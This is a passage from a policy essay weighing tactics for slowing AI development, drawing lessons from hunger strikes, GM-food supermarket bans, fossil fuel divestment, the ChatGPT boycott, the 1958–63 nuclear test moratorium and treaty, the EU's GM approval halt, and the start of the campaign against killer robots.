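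Elliot Callender, 22, began another hunger strike outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026 and was still there on the tenth day. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that he wants the company to stop working on AI that improves itself, stop training AI altogether, and spend at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that he also wants Anthropic to warn its roughly 250 million users about the danger.

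Anthropic could conceivably agree to the last of these demands. But it could not stay in business if it spent 80 percent of its revenue on lobbying, and including that demand makes it easy for the company to refuse the whole list. Just Stop Oil's single demand was better in this respect because a government could accept it and still function.

The experiments on blockades and vandalism are a poor guide to hunger strikes, because hunger strikers harm only themselves. That may make the public less hostile, but the harm to strikers is also the best reason not to encourage the tactic. A long fast can kill or cause lasting injury, and a movement whose members believe the world may soon end should worry about who volunteers.

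### Threats and violence

In November 2025 one of Stop AI's founders asked for access to the group's money, and when its leader refused, he hit the leader in the head several times. The leader recalled him saying that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Stop AI expelled him. He then disappeared, and a member warned the police that he might be a danger to people at AI companies. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices, although Stop AI members said they knew of no specific threat. He was still missing three months later.

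No one at OpenAI was hurt, but the story made the risk of violent activists national news. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence, and PauseAI added that it had no connection with the man or his group. This was right, and it was also sensible strategy, since Simpson and colleagues expect moderates to do better when they clearly separate themselves from radicals. But such statements work only if people notice them, and opponents have good reason to ignore them.

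Stop AI also changed its behaviour. Friends said the missing man had become consumed by the fear that AI would hurt his sister. An adviser to the group asked activists to stop claiming that AI might kill everyone by 2027, and members of Extinction Rebellion began teaching the group how to look after its people. Stop AI's last public event of 2025 was a vigil at San Francisco's City Hall, where members prayed for everyone's safety, including that of AI company staff.

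### Potential allies behind the door

AI company staff matter more to AI activists than oil workers did to Just Stop Oil. Few people on North Sea rigs were asking for fewer licences, whereas more than 1,000 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Some of them may be among the first people a blockade inconveniences or a threat frightens. If they react to disruption as the participants in Feinberg and colleagues' experiments did, they will identify less with the protesters when the protesters need them to speak up.

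Employees may respond better to a hunger strike. Callender said that the Anthropic employees he had talked to were sympathetic, according to InternetUA. But he would want to believe that, and they may have just been polite, as people tend to be to someone who has not eaten for days. Stronger evidence of support would be employees repeating one of his demands to their managers, or in public under their own names.

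## Putting pressure on companies: supermarkets, investors and AI labs

A corporate campaign tries to make a company's behaviour expensive, whereas blocking an office door costs the company very little. There are four main ways to do this. Customers can stop buying, investors and lenders can demand a higher return or withhold their money, and skilled people can refuse to work there. A bad reputation also makes a company easier to regulate, because politicians lose little by attacking it. The damage depends on how easily the company can replace what it loses.

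### How GM food left European supermarkets

British shoppers were at first willing to buy GM food. In the late 1990s Sainsbury's and Safeway sold a clearly labelled purée made from GM tomatoes. It cost about 18 percent less than ordinary purée, according to The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets?*. IATP, an American farm policy institute, reports that Sainsbury's version initially outsold more expensive brands by 30 percent. By contrast, American exporters mixed the GM soya that began arriving in 1996 with ordinary soya, and it ended up in processed foods that were no cheaper or tastier as a result.

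The frozen-food chain Iceland was the first supermarket to drop GM ingredients. In March 1998 it promised to remove them from its own-label foods by May, as Farmers Weekly's *Iceland pledge GM-free food* (1998) reported. Many in the food industry had said that nobody could guarantee imported soya was GM-free, but Iceland had found suppliers, mainly in the United States, who would keep GM and non-GM soya apart.

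Its rivals followed a year later. In March 1999 seven European chains formed a consortium to remove GM ingredients from their own-label foods, as Willman (1999) reported in the Financial Times. On 27 April Tesco, Britain's biggest supermarket, and Unilever, the world's largest food manufacturer, both announced bans. Nestlé and Cadbury joined them within days, according to the headlines listed in Farmers Weekly's *Northern Foods bans GM foods* (1999).

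The change cost the supermarkets little. More than 150 of Tesco's 20,000 own-label products, under 1 percent, contained modified soya or maize (Waugh, 1999, *Tesco and Unilever ban GM products banned*). Sainsbury's still had to review its products with more than 1,000 suppliers. But most non-GM food sold at no extra price (Levidow and Bijman, 2002, *Farm Inputs under Pressure from the European Food Industry*), so shoppers had no reason to object.

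Supermarkets acted against GM food without most shoppers demanding it. Tesco did so after a survey in which one in four customers wanted GM products off the shelves, according to Farmers Weekly's *Now Big Guns say No to GM* (1999). Marks & Spencer told a House of Lords inquiry that its customers had insisted on a ban, but when the lords asked how many, the percentage turned out to be rather small. Because even fewer customers wanted GM food, a supermarket that kept it risked losing some customers and could expect to gain almost none.

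Supermarkets risked losing customers because shoppers could easily go to another chain. Mohorčich (2018), in *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us*, draws on the work of Rachel Schurman and William Munro to explain why European retailers were so vulnerable. After two decades of mergers, a few large chains competed fiercely, often on the quality of their food. They could also dictate terms to their suppliers. Monsanto needed the food industry to accept its crops, but the industry could buy ordinary soya from someone else.

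Own-label food made retailers more nervous, since a scare about one product could damage the name on thousands of others. Nicholas Kalaitzandonakes and Jos Bijman argued that a few chains also used GM bans to promote their own labels, which forced the others to keep up (summarised in CropChoice's *Food company policies affect biotech acceptance?*, 2003). Shoppers in Britain, Switzerland and Japan had similar attitudes to GM food, but bans were widespread in Britain and Switzerland, where own labels sold well, and absent in Japan, where they did not. The comparison covered only seven countries, too few to settle the matter, but it suggests that activists should look for a company that could profit from giving way.

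The bans soon affected people far from the protests. French-owned chains took their policy to Spain, and farmers outside Europe avoided GM seed in case European buyers refused the crop. A similar movement in the United States had a negligible impact, according to *Targeting capital* (Schurman and Munro, 2009). Retailers there had less power over the companies that handled and processed food.

The supermarkets were less firm about animal feed, which requires far more soya and maize. They had promised not to sell poultry or pork from animals raised on GM feed, but Asda dropped its promise on poultry and eggs in 2010, and by 2013 every big British chain except Waitrose had abandoned the policy. Hardly anyone complained, and a company that makes a promise because it fears its customers' reaction has little reason to keep it once they lose interest.

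### What investors pledged

The American writer Bill McKibben and 350.org, the climate group he founded, launched the fossil fuel divestment campaign in 2012. They asked universities, churches and pension funds to immediately stop buying shares and bonds in fossil fuel companies and to sell any they held within five years. By September 2014, 181 institutions with $50 billion in assets had made commitments. A year later, 436 institutions with $2.6 trillion had done so, according to IR Impact's *Movement to divest from fossil fuels grows 50-fold in past year* (2015). By November 2025, the total had reached 1,667 institutions with $40.76 trillion, according to CleanTechnica's *Trillions Of Dollars Committed To Fossil Fuel Divestment* (2025).

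These sums count everything the institutions manage, including their government bonds and office blocks, rather than what they took out of fossil fuels. An institution counts in full even if it has promised only to avoid coal. Campaigners have sometimes blurred this. In 2021 Stand.earth's *New report* described $39.2 trillion as capital "blocked" from fossil fuels. *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign* (Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury, 2013) estimated that university endowments and public pension funds typically held 2 to 5 percent of their assets in fossil fuel shares. If that were true of every institution on the 2025 list, complete divestment would mean selling shares worth $0.8 trillion to $2 trillion. Campaigners who quote the $40 trillion figure should say that it measures total assets.

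### Why selling shares changes so little

When a university sells its Exxon shares, Exxon loses no money, because another investor buys them. The sale can hurt Exxon only indirectly. If many investors sell, the share price falls until others are willing to buy, and those buyers get a higher return on what they paid. This return is the company's cost of capital. A project has to earn at least that much to be worth building, so a higher cost of capital should mean fewer oil wells.

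Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, worked out how large this effect is. They divided American shares into "clean" and "dirty" and asked how much the cost of capital of dirty companies rises, relative to clean ones, when some investors refuse to hold them. Their approximate formula is:

Rise in cost of capital ≈ P × D × [s ÷ (1 − s)] × (1 − r²)

P is the extra yearly return that investors demand for holding shares instead of something safe, about 6 percent. D is the dirty companies' share of the market, 27 percent. Investors who shun those companies hold a fraction s of all investors' wealth, about 2 percent, so s ÷ (1 − s) compares the wealth of those who sell with the wealth of those left to buy. The correlation between the returns on clean and dirty shares, r, was 0.93. If the returns moved together perfectly, r would be 1 and the effect would be zero,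 because buyers would accept either kind in place of the other.

With these numbers the formula gives 6% × 0.27 × 0.0204 × 0.135, or about 0.0045 percent. A dirty company that raised $1 billion would have to earn its investors roughly $45,000 more a year, which is too little to deter it from drilling a well. Even with s at about a third, the highest estimate of socially conscious investing, the extra cost would be about $1.1 million a year, or 0.11 percent of the money raised. Berk and van Binsbergen calculate that more than 80 percent of the market would have to take part before the effect became significant.

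Berk and van Binsbergen also checked what happened when companies joined or left an index of socially responsible American firms. Joining raised a company's share price by 0.24 percent on average, which they could not distinguish from zero. But *Market reaction to fossil fuel divestment announcements* found that fossil fuel companies' share prices fell after 116 announcements between 2014 and 2019. The two results are compatible, because investors may take an announcement as a sign that stricter laws are coming, which would lower the price even if there were plenty of buyers.

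Investors who sell their shares also give up their votes, probably to someone who cares less about the climate. Berk and van Binsbergen therefore recommend buying shares and using the votes, or paying for worthwhile projects that nobody else would fund.

### Loans and stigma

Banks are harder to replace than shareholders. In 2020 the finance chief of Whitehaven Coal, an Australian mining company, said its banking relationships were strong. Three years later he said it was "increasingly difficult" for a coal producer to attract outside funding. Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, studied what happened to coal companies when banks decided to stop lending to the industry. Those banks had previously provided 60 percent of the industry's debt financing.

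Some coal companies relied on these banks more than others. An increase of one standard deviation in that reliance cut the debt a company issued by 20 percent a year, and few companies found the money elsewhere. Power plants owned by the more reliant companies were also more likely to close. The working paper estimated that the policies had prevented one gigaton of carbon emissions, but the published version lowered the estimate to 0.62 gigatons.

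The coal industry was an unusually good target because it builds expensive plants with borrowed money, and switching banks is harder when the new bank doesn't know the borrower as the old one did. Enough large banks also took part to limit coal companies' other options. By contrast, when American regulators pushed a smaller set of banks to drop certain borrowers, those borrowers found other lenders.

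The results for oil and gas are less encouraging. *Does the fossil fuel divestment movement impact new oil and gas fundraising?* (Cojoianu, Ascui and colleagues, 2021) found that in countries with more divestment pledges, less finance went to domestic oil and gas companies. But in countries with strict environmental policies, more finance went to oil and gas companies abroad. Worldwide, the industry's funding still grew by more than 8 percent a year, Ascui told the University of Edinburgh Business School (2021).

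Ansar and colleagues had expected the direct effects of divestment to be small, with coal the most vulnerable and debt easier to cut off than shares. They thought stigma would do the industry much more harm. Restrictive laws on the targeted companies followed almost every divestment campaign they reviewed, from apartheid South Africa to tobacco. Tobacco companies faced such laws even though only about 80 funds, out of a likely 1,000 or more, ever sold most of their tobacco shares.

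This argument is plausible but hard to test, because governments also had cancer research and lung patients to consider when they regulated tobacco. According to S&P Global, Shell listed the divestment campaign in an annual report as a risk that could have a "material adverse effect" on its share price. This shows that Shell had noticed the campaign, but companies list many risks to protect themselves from lawsuits. If divestment works through stigma, a famous university that publicly sells a few shares may achieve more than a large fund that sells quietly.

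### The ChatGPT boycott

QuitGPT, a campaign to persuade people to cancel ChatGPT, began in January 2026. It objected, among other things, to American immigration authorities using OpenAI's technology. The campaign grew quickly at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to a $200 million contract with the Pentagon.

The organisers' figures are hard to interpret because they count different things. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* reported a claim that 700,000 users had committed to the boycott. A later claim of 1.5 million, according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT*, combined people who had cancelled subscriptions, shared messages or registered on the website. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* later gave a figure of 2.5 million signatures, but people who signed without cancelling a subscription cost OpenAI nothing.

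Independent data show that many people did leave, at least for a while. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that on 28 February Americans deleted the ChatGPT app at nearly four times the previous day's rate. *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (Shopifreaks, 2026) puts March uninstalls at about five times those of a year earlier, and April's at a little over twice. But deleting an app does not cancel a subscription, and many of those people may have used the free version. The campaign probably embarrassed the company more than it reduced its revenue. Sam Altman later called the Pentagon deal "opportunistic and sloppy".

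The larger problem for anyone who wants to slow AI is that users who left ChatGPT often switched to another frontier model, whereas shoppers who avoided GM soya bought ordinary soya. Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026) describes the immediate gain for Claude. Switching between models may punish a company for a military contract, but it does nothing to slow the development of AI.

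### Staff, job applicants and scorecards

Google's decision in 2018 not to renew Project Maven is still the best-known success of employee protest at an AI company. Employees have found it hard to repeat. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 workers after sit-ins over Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government, and kept the contract. In 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. As with animal feed, the company could later withdraw the concession it had made.

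Protest can also work by dividing managers. *From Streets to Suites*, a study of German drug companies, found that the anti-biotechnology movement weakened biotechnology's champions inside these firms, and some companies moved investment away from biotechnology projects in Germany. Open disagreement among AI company staff, as in their 2026 letter, might have a similar effect.

Some campaigners try to discourage people from applying. In 2024 more than 1,100 students and young workers pledged not to take jobs at Google or Amazon because of Nimbus. A good researcher is much harder to replace than a shareholder, but the pledge has the same weakness as divestment because it keeps out the people most likely to object from the inside. It would hurt the companies most if the few people with rare skills signed it, but those are also the people to whom companies offer the highest pay.

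Scorecards give employees, customers and journalists something specific to complain about. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2025 gave its best grade, a C+, to Anthropic, and no company scored above a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control. But the top company can advertise that it ranked first, even with a poor grade. A complaint about one broken promise, like PauseAI's letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro, is harder to use in advertising and easier for the company to resolve.

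### Do AI labs care about lost sales?

Harrison argued in 2023 that corporate campaigns were unlikely to stop AI development, because labs cared less about short-term profit than biotechnology firms had. OpenAI had lost about $540 million in 2022, but investors kept funding it. Many people also used its products for free. Harrison still thought public pressure might win extra safety policies.

This was a fair description of a young company funded by investors, but it needs updating. According to Shopifreaks, OpenAI fell short of its revenue targets, and its finance chief warned that it might be unable to pay for future computing contracts unless it grew faster. OpenAI had also missed a user target for the end of 2025, too early for QuitGPT to have caused it. Labs may still tolerate losses, but they need growing sales to persuade investors to pay for the next model. A boycott by paying business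 customers would therefore worry them far more than one by free users, who cost money to serve.

### Who could refuse to sell AI?

Supermarkets could refuse Monsanto's product and lose almost nothing, so activists did not have to persuade Monsanto. An AI campaign would need a company or institution in a similar position.

| Possible refuser | What refusing would cost it | What refusing could achieve |
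|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies | A great deal, since the largest invest in AI labs or build their own models | Could stop a lab from training a model |
| Lenders to data centres | Interest payments, which another lender may be glad to take | Slower construction, if enough big lenders refuse |
| App stores | Fees and annoyed users | Little, since people can use a website |
| Insurers | Some premiums | Dearer or fewer risky uses of AI |
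| Businesses, hospitals and universities | Little, if a rival model does the job | Safety conditions in contracts |

The cloud companies could do the most to stop a lab, but they have the strongest reasons not to. Pressure on lenders would most resemble the campaign against coal, because data centres are expensive and their builders often borrow. But banks pulled out of coal when many of them expected the industry to decline, and few expect AI to decline.

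Large customers look like the most promising substitute for the supermarkets if the campaign wants safer products more than a halt. A group of universities or health services could copy the seven food chains and agree to buy only models that outside experts had tested before release. A developer that refused would lose all these customers at once, and a rival that accepted would gain them, as Iceland hoped to gain shoppers. But the agreement would not cover models that a lab kept for its own research, which worry many of its employees most.

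## Winning a moratorium: nuclear tests and GM crops

Companies can drop a promise once their customers lose interest, as the supermarkets did with animal feed, so campaigns that want to halt a technology usually turn to governments. Opponents of nuclear tests and of GM crops both won a halt from governments, though neither got quite what they had asked for. The rules governments followed in deciding mattered about as much as how many people were angry.

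### The test moratorium of 1958

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain set off 231 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified documents (Burr and Montford, 2003). President Eisenhower was interested in stopping the tests as early as May 1954, mainly because they made his country look bad. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his advisers. But the Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon wanted to continue, and he was reluctant to overrule them.

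In November 1957 the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) introduced itself with a newspaper advertisement written by Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, and signed by 48 prominent Americans. The advertisement asked every country to stop nuclear testing immediately and called this "a place to begin on the larger question of armaments control", according to Wittner's *Looking Back*. SANE soon had about 25,000 members, according to *Nuclear Protest Movements*.

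At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its nuclear tests, which made the United States look like the side refusing to stop. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, feared losing allies such as Japan, Germany and Britain. He warned Eisenhower that "the slight military gains" from more tests would be "outweighed by the political losses", according to Peace and Health Blog's *From the partial test ban treaty to a nuclear weapons free world* (2023).

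Scientists had helped to make the military gains from further testing look slight. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reported that by the end of 1958 the United States should lead the Soviet Union in nearly every size of weapon, so a halt would preserve an American advantage. That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to detect violations of a test ban. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect a one-kiloton explosion in the atmosphere and nine in ten underground explosions of five kilotons, about a third of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries hurried through some last tests before treaty talks opened on 31 October.

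Wittner calls public concern a key factor in the moratorium, and the documents mostly support him, because Eisenhower and Dulles kept bringing up America's image. But Dulles seems to have worried more about opinion abroad than about American voters. The Japanese petitioners may have influenced him as much as SANE did.

### Three years without a treaty

The moratorium was voluntary, and any of the three governments could end it at any time. The negotiators in Geneva were supposed to replace it with a treaty, but a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. In January 1959 the Americans announced that new data showed this problem was much worse than the Geneva experts had thought. The Soviet delegation called the announcement a diversion. The data were misleading, because Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet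 Union. Their work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years.

The two sides nearly reached a deal anyway. By the spring of 1960 they had agreed to ban all tests except small underground ones and to cover those with a further moratorium. A summit in Paris was to settle how long the moratorium would last and how many inspections each country would allow. The chance of a deal ended after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May.

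The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later and atmospheric tests the next spring. Together they tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, a faster rate than before the moratorium. The weapons laboratories and generals on both sides had wanted to resume throughout the moratorium, and because it was voluntary, their opponents had no binding commitment to hold them to.

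### Women Strike for Peace and the 1963 treaty

The new tests brought in new campaigners. On 1 November 1961 women in 60 American cities went on strike for a day against the arms race. *The Power of Women Strike for Peace* (Robinson, 2021) notes that the usual figure of 50,000 strikers comes from the organisers and that the movement's own historian could not verify it. Many of the women belonged to SANE but found its male leaders too slow. They used the slogan "Pure Milk Not Poison", lobbied Congress constantly, and sent 50 delegates to the disarmament talks in Geneva.

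Women Strike for Peace also learned from the trouble that accusations of communism had caused SANE. It kept no membership list, so the House Un-American Activities Committee could not demand one. The committee summoned 14 of the group's leaders in December 1962, but the hearing embarrassed the committee far more than the women. Supporters brought their children and handed the witnesses roses, and one witness explained that mothers putting breakfast on the table saw strontium-90 along with the Wheaties and milk.

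Two months earlier the Cuban missile crisis had brought the superpowers close to war, and Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, now both wanted an agreement. Cousins was about to visit Khrushchev on behalf of the Pope, and Kennedy asked him to take a message about a test ban. Inspections were still the obstacle. Khrushchev believed that the Americans would accept two to four a year and persuaded his colleagues to allow two or three. The Americans then asked for eight to ten, and he felt tricked.

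Both sides had reasons for their numbers. American officials had originally wanted 20 inspections a year, enough to check a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory, which implies they expected about 100. Suppose the Soviet Union hid five tests among those 100 tremors and inspectors chose which to visit at random. Twenty visits would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one test, eight visits about one in three, and three visits only about one in seven. Inspectors with good intelligence would do better. But Khrushchev saw each visit as a chance to spy, and he later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was.

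Cousins talked with Khrushchev for six hours in April 1963 and persuaded him that the dispute was an honest misunderstanding. Cousins then urged Kennedy to make a dramatic speech about peace and drafted a version of it. Kennedy spoke at American University on 10 June, and Khrushchev was delighted. In July, negotiators in Moscow finished a treaty in ten days.

They did so by leaving out underground tests, which they could not check. Air sampling and other methods could detect atmospheric tests from far away, so banning those required no inspectors. ACDA's *Comprehensive Test Ban*, an official history by the American arms control agency, says a complete ban was impossible in 1963 because the two sides disagreed about how to verify a ban on underground tests. The United States had first offered a partial ban in 1959, but Khrushchev rejected the idea until the spring of 1963.

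Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later said that the credit for persuading the president belonged to Women Strike for Peace, SANE and Linus Pauling, "not to the arms controllers inside government". This is unusually good evidence, since insiders rarely credit protesters. But Kennedy also hoped that a treaty would slow the spread of nuclear weapons, above all to China. The military chiefs, whose opposition could have defeated the treaty in the Senate, accepted it only on conditions that included further testing. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

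The treaty greatly reduced fallout, which was what most parents had wanted. It also made underground testing routine. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit the arms race but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests more expensive. France and China never signed. France went on to conduct 50 atmospheric tests in the Pacific, and China conducted its last in 1980.

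The movement shrank after 1963 because the public grew complacent, according to Waging Nonviolence's *Mass mobilization stopped nuclear war*. A treaty banning all tests did not follow until 1996. By then, monitors had improved enough to detect explosions above one kiloton with high probability, which removed the main technical objection, but the American Senate still rejected the treaty.

### How five governments stopped GM approvals

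Opponents of GM crops had a great advantage over opponents of nuclear tests. A 1990 law barred anyone from selling a GM crop in the European Union without EU approval, so they did not have to persuade anyone to stop doing something. At first the law hardly hindered the industry. FoodNavigator's *EU* (2005) counts 18 GM products approved between October 1991 and October 1998, and only Denmark, Greece and Austria consistently opposed them.

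Public opinion then gave other governments a reason to change sides, although the usual figures for the rise in opposition, such as 33 to 51 percent in Britain, can mislead. *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell 2000) gives 53 percent for Britain and explains that such percentages cover only the "decided public", people whose answers fitted one of three common patterns. Across the EU, opponents rose from 39 to 53 percent of that group but only from 20 to 24 percent of everyone interviewed, while supporters fell from 32 to 21 percent of everyone interviewed. Most Europeans had no settled view, so a minister who blocked GM food was unlikely to anger many people.

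Some governments acted alone first. Austria and Luxembourg banned a GM maize that the EU had approved. In July 1998 France announced a two-year halt on GM plants, such as oilseed rape, that might cross with other species (Emmott, in *Towards a Meaningful Moratorium on GMOs*). The EU's scientists found no new evidence to justify Austria's ban, but in December 1999 Reuters reported that the European Commission, the EU's executive, was unlikely to sue soon (republished by IATP).

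Green parties had also entered government. In March 1999 they held 11 ministerial posts in the EU and ran the environment ministries of Germany, France, Italy and Finland. European Voice (1999) remarked that the expected ecological revolution had not happened. In June, two of those ministries helped to stop GM approvals.

When EU countries disagreed about a GM product, their ministers could approve it only by a qualified majority, which was then 62 of 87 votes. In June 1999 Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would have new approvals suspended until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. Together they had 30 votes, enough to block any approval because the other countries had only 57. Seven more countries, including Germany, promised "a thoroughly precautionary approach" in a second statement, reproduced in eu.dk's *Erklæringer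 om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999). Britain, Ireland and Portugal signed neither statement.

Nobody could officially call this a moratorium. The ministers' lawyers had advised that suspending the law would not be possible, according to Hansard (1999), the record of the British Parliament. Jürgen Trittin, Germany's Green environment minister, told reporters that the moratorium would be de facto, "though legally-speaking we cannot call it that" (Down To Earth, *Moratorium on GMOS*, 1999).

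The five governments' veto was limited, however, because the Commission had the legal power to approve a product itself if ministers could not agree. For five years it did not, even though it had said that it was obliged to keep processing applications. The minority could therefore block approvals only as long as the Commission was unwilling to override them on an unpopular subject. The protests probably mattered most by contributing to that unwillingness.

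### How the GM moratorium ended

The EU eventually met the five governments' condition. David Byrne, the health commissioner, tried to restart approvals once ministers had agreed on labelling rules, but six governments insisted on waiting until the European Parliament had passed them too (Just Food's *Byrne GM move blocked by EU member states*). With the rules in place, ministers deadlocked again in April 2004 over an insect-resistant sweetcorn called Bt11. This time the Commission used its power and, on 19 May, allowed companies to import and sell the sweetcorn, but not to grow it (Agence Europe's *Commission authorises import and sales of Bt 11 genetically modified sweetcorn*, 2004).

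By then the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In September 2006, its panel ruled that, despite the EU's denials, a moratorium had existed from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused "undue delays". It found such delays for 24 of 27 products, according to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a page by the US trade office. It also found that the national bans lacked proper risk assessments. But the ruling did not forbid every moratorium, and the panel recommended no action on the general one because the EU had since approved a product (Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*). The ruling came more than two years after the moratorium had ended.

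The restart barely changed what European farmers planted. In June 2005 environment ministers voted to let five countries keep their restrictions on eight approved GM products, the first time a qualified majority had rejected the Commission's proposals on GM products (Times Higher Education's *Council's refusal to lift national restrictions casts doubt over GMO rules* (2005)). Since 2015 any member state has been able to ban the growing of an approved crop on its territory. In 2018 farmers in the EU grew about 0.1 million hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. The five-year halt was only part of the reason, since national bans and the supermarkets' refusal to stock GM food lasted longer.

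The new labels did not persuade the public to support GM food either. In 2005 the EU's Eurobarometer survey found that only 27 percent of people thought GM food should be encouraged, although 52 percent were optimistic about biotechnology in general.

The restrictions have proved weaker against newer methods. In June 2026 the EU adopted a law on plants made by gene editing, which can alter a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. The law treats a plant much like a conventional crop if its changes could have arisen naturally or through ordinary breeding (Lithuania's Ministry of Environment, *European Parliament adopts new rules on genomic techniques*, 2026). Countries may still ban growing other gene-edited plants. Most of the rules apply from 2028. Inf'OGM (2026), a French publication critical of GM crops, says the law deregulates the vast majority of the new plants. An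 AI moratorium would face a similar problem if it defined the systems it covered by how developers build them, because the methods change every year or two.

### Seeds that would not grow

A third halt got much less attention. In March 1998 an American seed company and the US Department of Agriculture patented a way to make crops whose seeds would be sterile, so that farmers would have to buy new seed every year. RAFI, a small Canadian group, called it "Terminator" technology. Monsanto, which was trying to buy the seed company, promised in October 1999 not to commercialise it. In May 2000 the countries in the United Nations biodiversity convention recommended that governments approve no field trials until there was adequate scientific evidence about the risks.

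The recommendation is not legally binding and the United States never joined the convention, yet no company has sold such seeds. In 2006 some governments tried and failed to replace the moratorium with case-by-case decisions. The convention works by consensus, so restrictions are hard to win but also hard to remove. We can learn little from this case about stopping an established industry, though, because nobody was yet making money from sterile seeds.

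### What the halts had in common

| Condition | Nuclear tests | GM crops in the EU | Sterile seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal is enough | No: without a deal, testing continued | Yes: without a majority or the Commission's consent, nothing new went on sale | Partly: each government could refuse trials |
| Allies in office | Kennedy and Britain's Harold Macmillan | Green ministers, and governments already opposed | Governments of countries where farmers save seed |
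| Others can check | Yes in the atmosphere, poorly underground | Yes: laboratories can identify GM crops | Yes: plant the seeds and wait |
| Agreeing costs little | Yes: underground tests continued | Yes: ordinary crops were available | Yes: nobody sold the seeds |

The campaign for a test ban succeeded without the first condition, a veto, so a veto is helpful but not essential. Because it had no veto, the campaign had to get all three governments to agree, and it got a weaker ban.

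### Who could refuse on AI?

AI is closer to nuclear tests in this respect. In most countries a company can train a more capable model without permission, so if governments fail to agree, training continues. Campaigners who want to copy the five European governments would first need a law that requires approval. That may be easier to pass than a pause, because it forbids nothing by itself. Europe adopted its approval law when few people had heard of GM crops, and the law stopped very little for eight years, but it was already in place when opinion changed.

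A few permits already exist. Local authorities can refuse a data centre, but the developer can often build in another town. Export controls reach further because a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government decides where it may export some of them. Refusing those exports could slow the supply of new chips, but it wouldn't affect chips already in use. The group veto in PauseAI UK's proposed treaty resembles the EU's voting rule, but countries would have to join the treaty first, and any of them could refuse.

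Allies matter most when they hold one of these vetoes. The French and Italian environment ministers could vote against a GM crop themselves. Bernie Sanders can introduce a bill to pause AI, but it needs a majority in both houses and probably the president's support. The parliamentarians who wrote to Andy Burnham could only ask him. A sympathetic minister in charge of export licences might help the campaign more than another 50 signatures.

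### What could inspectors measure?

In 1963 governments banned the nuclear tests they could detect, and the weapons laboratories continued testing underground. An AI treaty might have a similar result. If it covered only the largest training runs, which are the easiest to detect, companies would put more effort into better methods and smaller experiments, and the public might conclude that the problem was solved.

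Random inspections would also deter secret AI training runs less than secret nuclear tests, because a single training run might gain a country a lot. With 20 inspections for 100 tremors, a single hidden test had only a one in five chance of being found. Eisenhower's officials could accept those odds because one more test gained a country little.

The mistaken earthquake estimates suggest that AI campaigners could now ask for open research on verification. If only companies and intelligence agencies know how well monitoring works, an official who dislikes a treaty can say it would fail, and outsiders will struggle to show otherwise.

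### What would a rival gain by carrying on?

The superpowers could tolerate French and Chinese tests because both countries were far behind them. Europe could tolerate American GM maize because eating something else did Europeans little harm. An AI pause would do much more harm to the countries that joined if a close competitor stayed out. America's military chiefs argued along these lines in April 1963, saying that only an energetic test programme could maintain superiority. But Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought the United States ran a greater risk without a treaty than with one. AI campaigners need defence ministers to reach the same conclusion about a pause, and few have said so publicly.

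But a pause would not need every country to join. How long it could last depends on how far behind the most advanced country outside it is. If the United States and China both stopped and the next country was two years behind, they could pause for somewhat less than two years before it caught up. If either stayed out, the other would probably not pause at all.

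## Seeking a ban before the harm arrives: the campaign against killer robots

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has already tried to get the United States and Russia to accept a treaty on AI. After 13 years, most of the world's governments support it, but there is still no treaty, and autonomous weapons are starting to appear in wars.

### The landmine model

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before anyone deployed them. The following April it launched the campaign in London with several other organisations, including Mines Action Canada, the British group Article 36 and a committee of academics who worked on robotics. Jody Williams, who had shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines, was one of its best-known supporters. Many other supporters had also campaigned against landmines or cluster bombs,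 and they hoped to repeat that success with autonomous weapons.

The landmine campaign began in 1992, when mines were killing or maiming an estimated 26,000 people a year. Governments first discussed the problem under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 United Nations treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. The CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a decision, and in 1996 it produced only weak restrictions on mines. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting every government to return in December 1997 to sign a complete ban.

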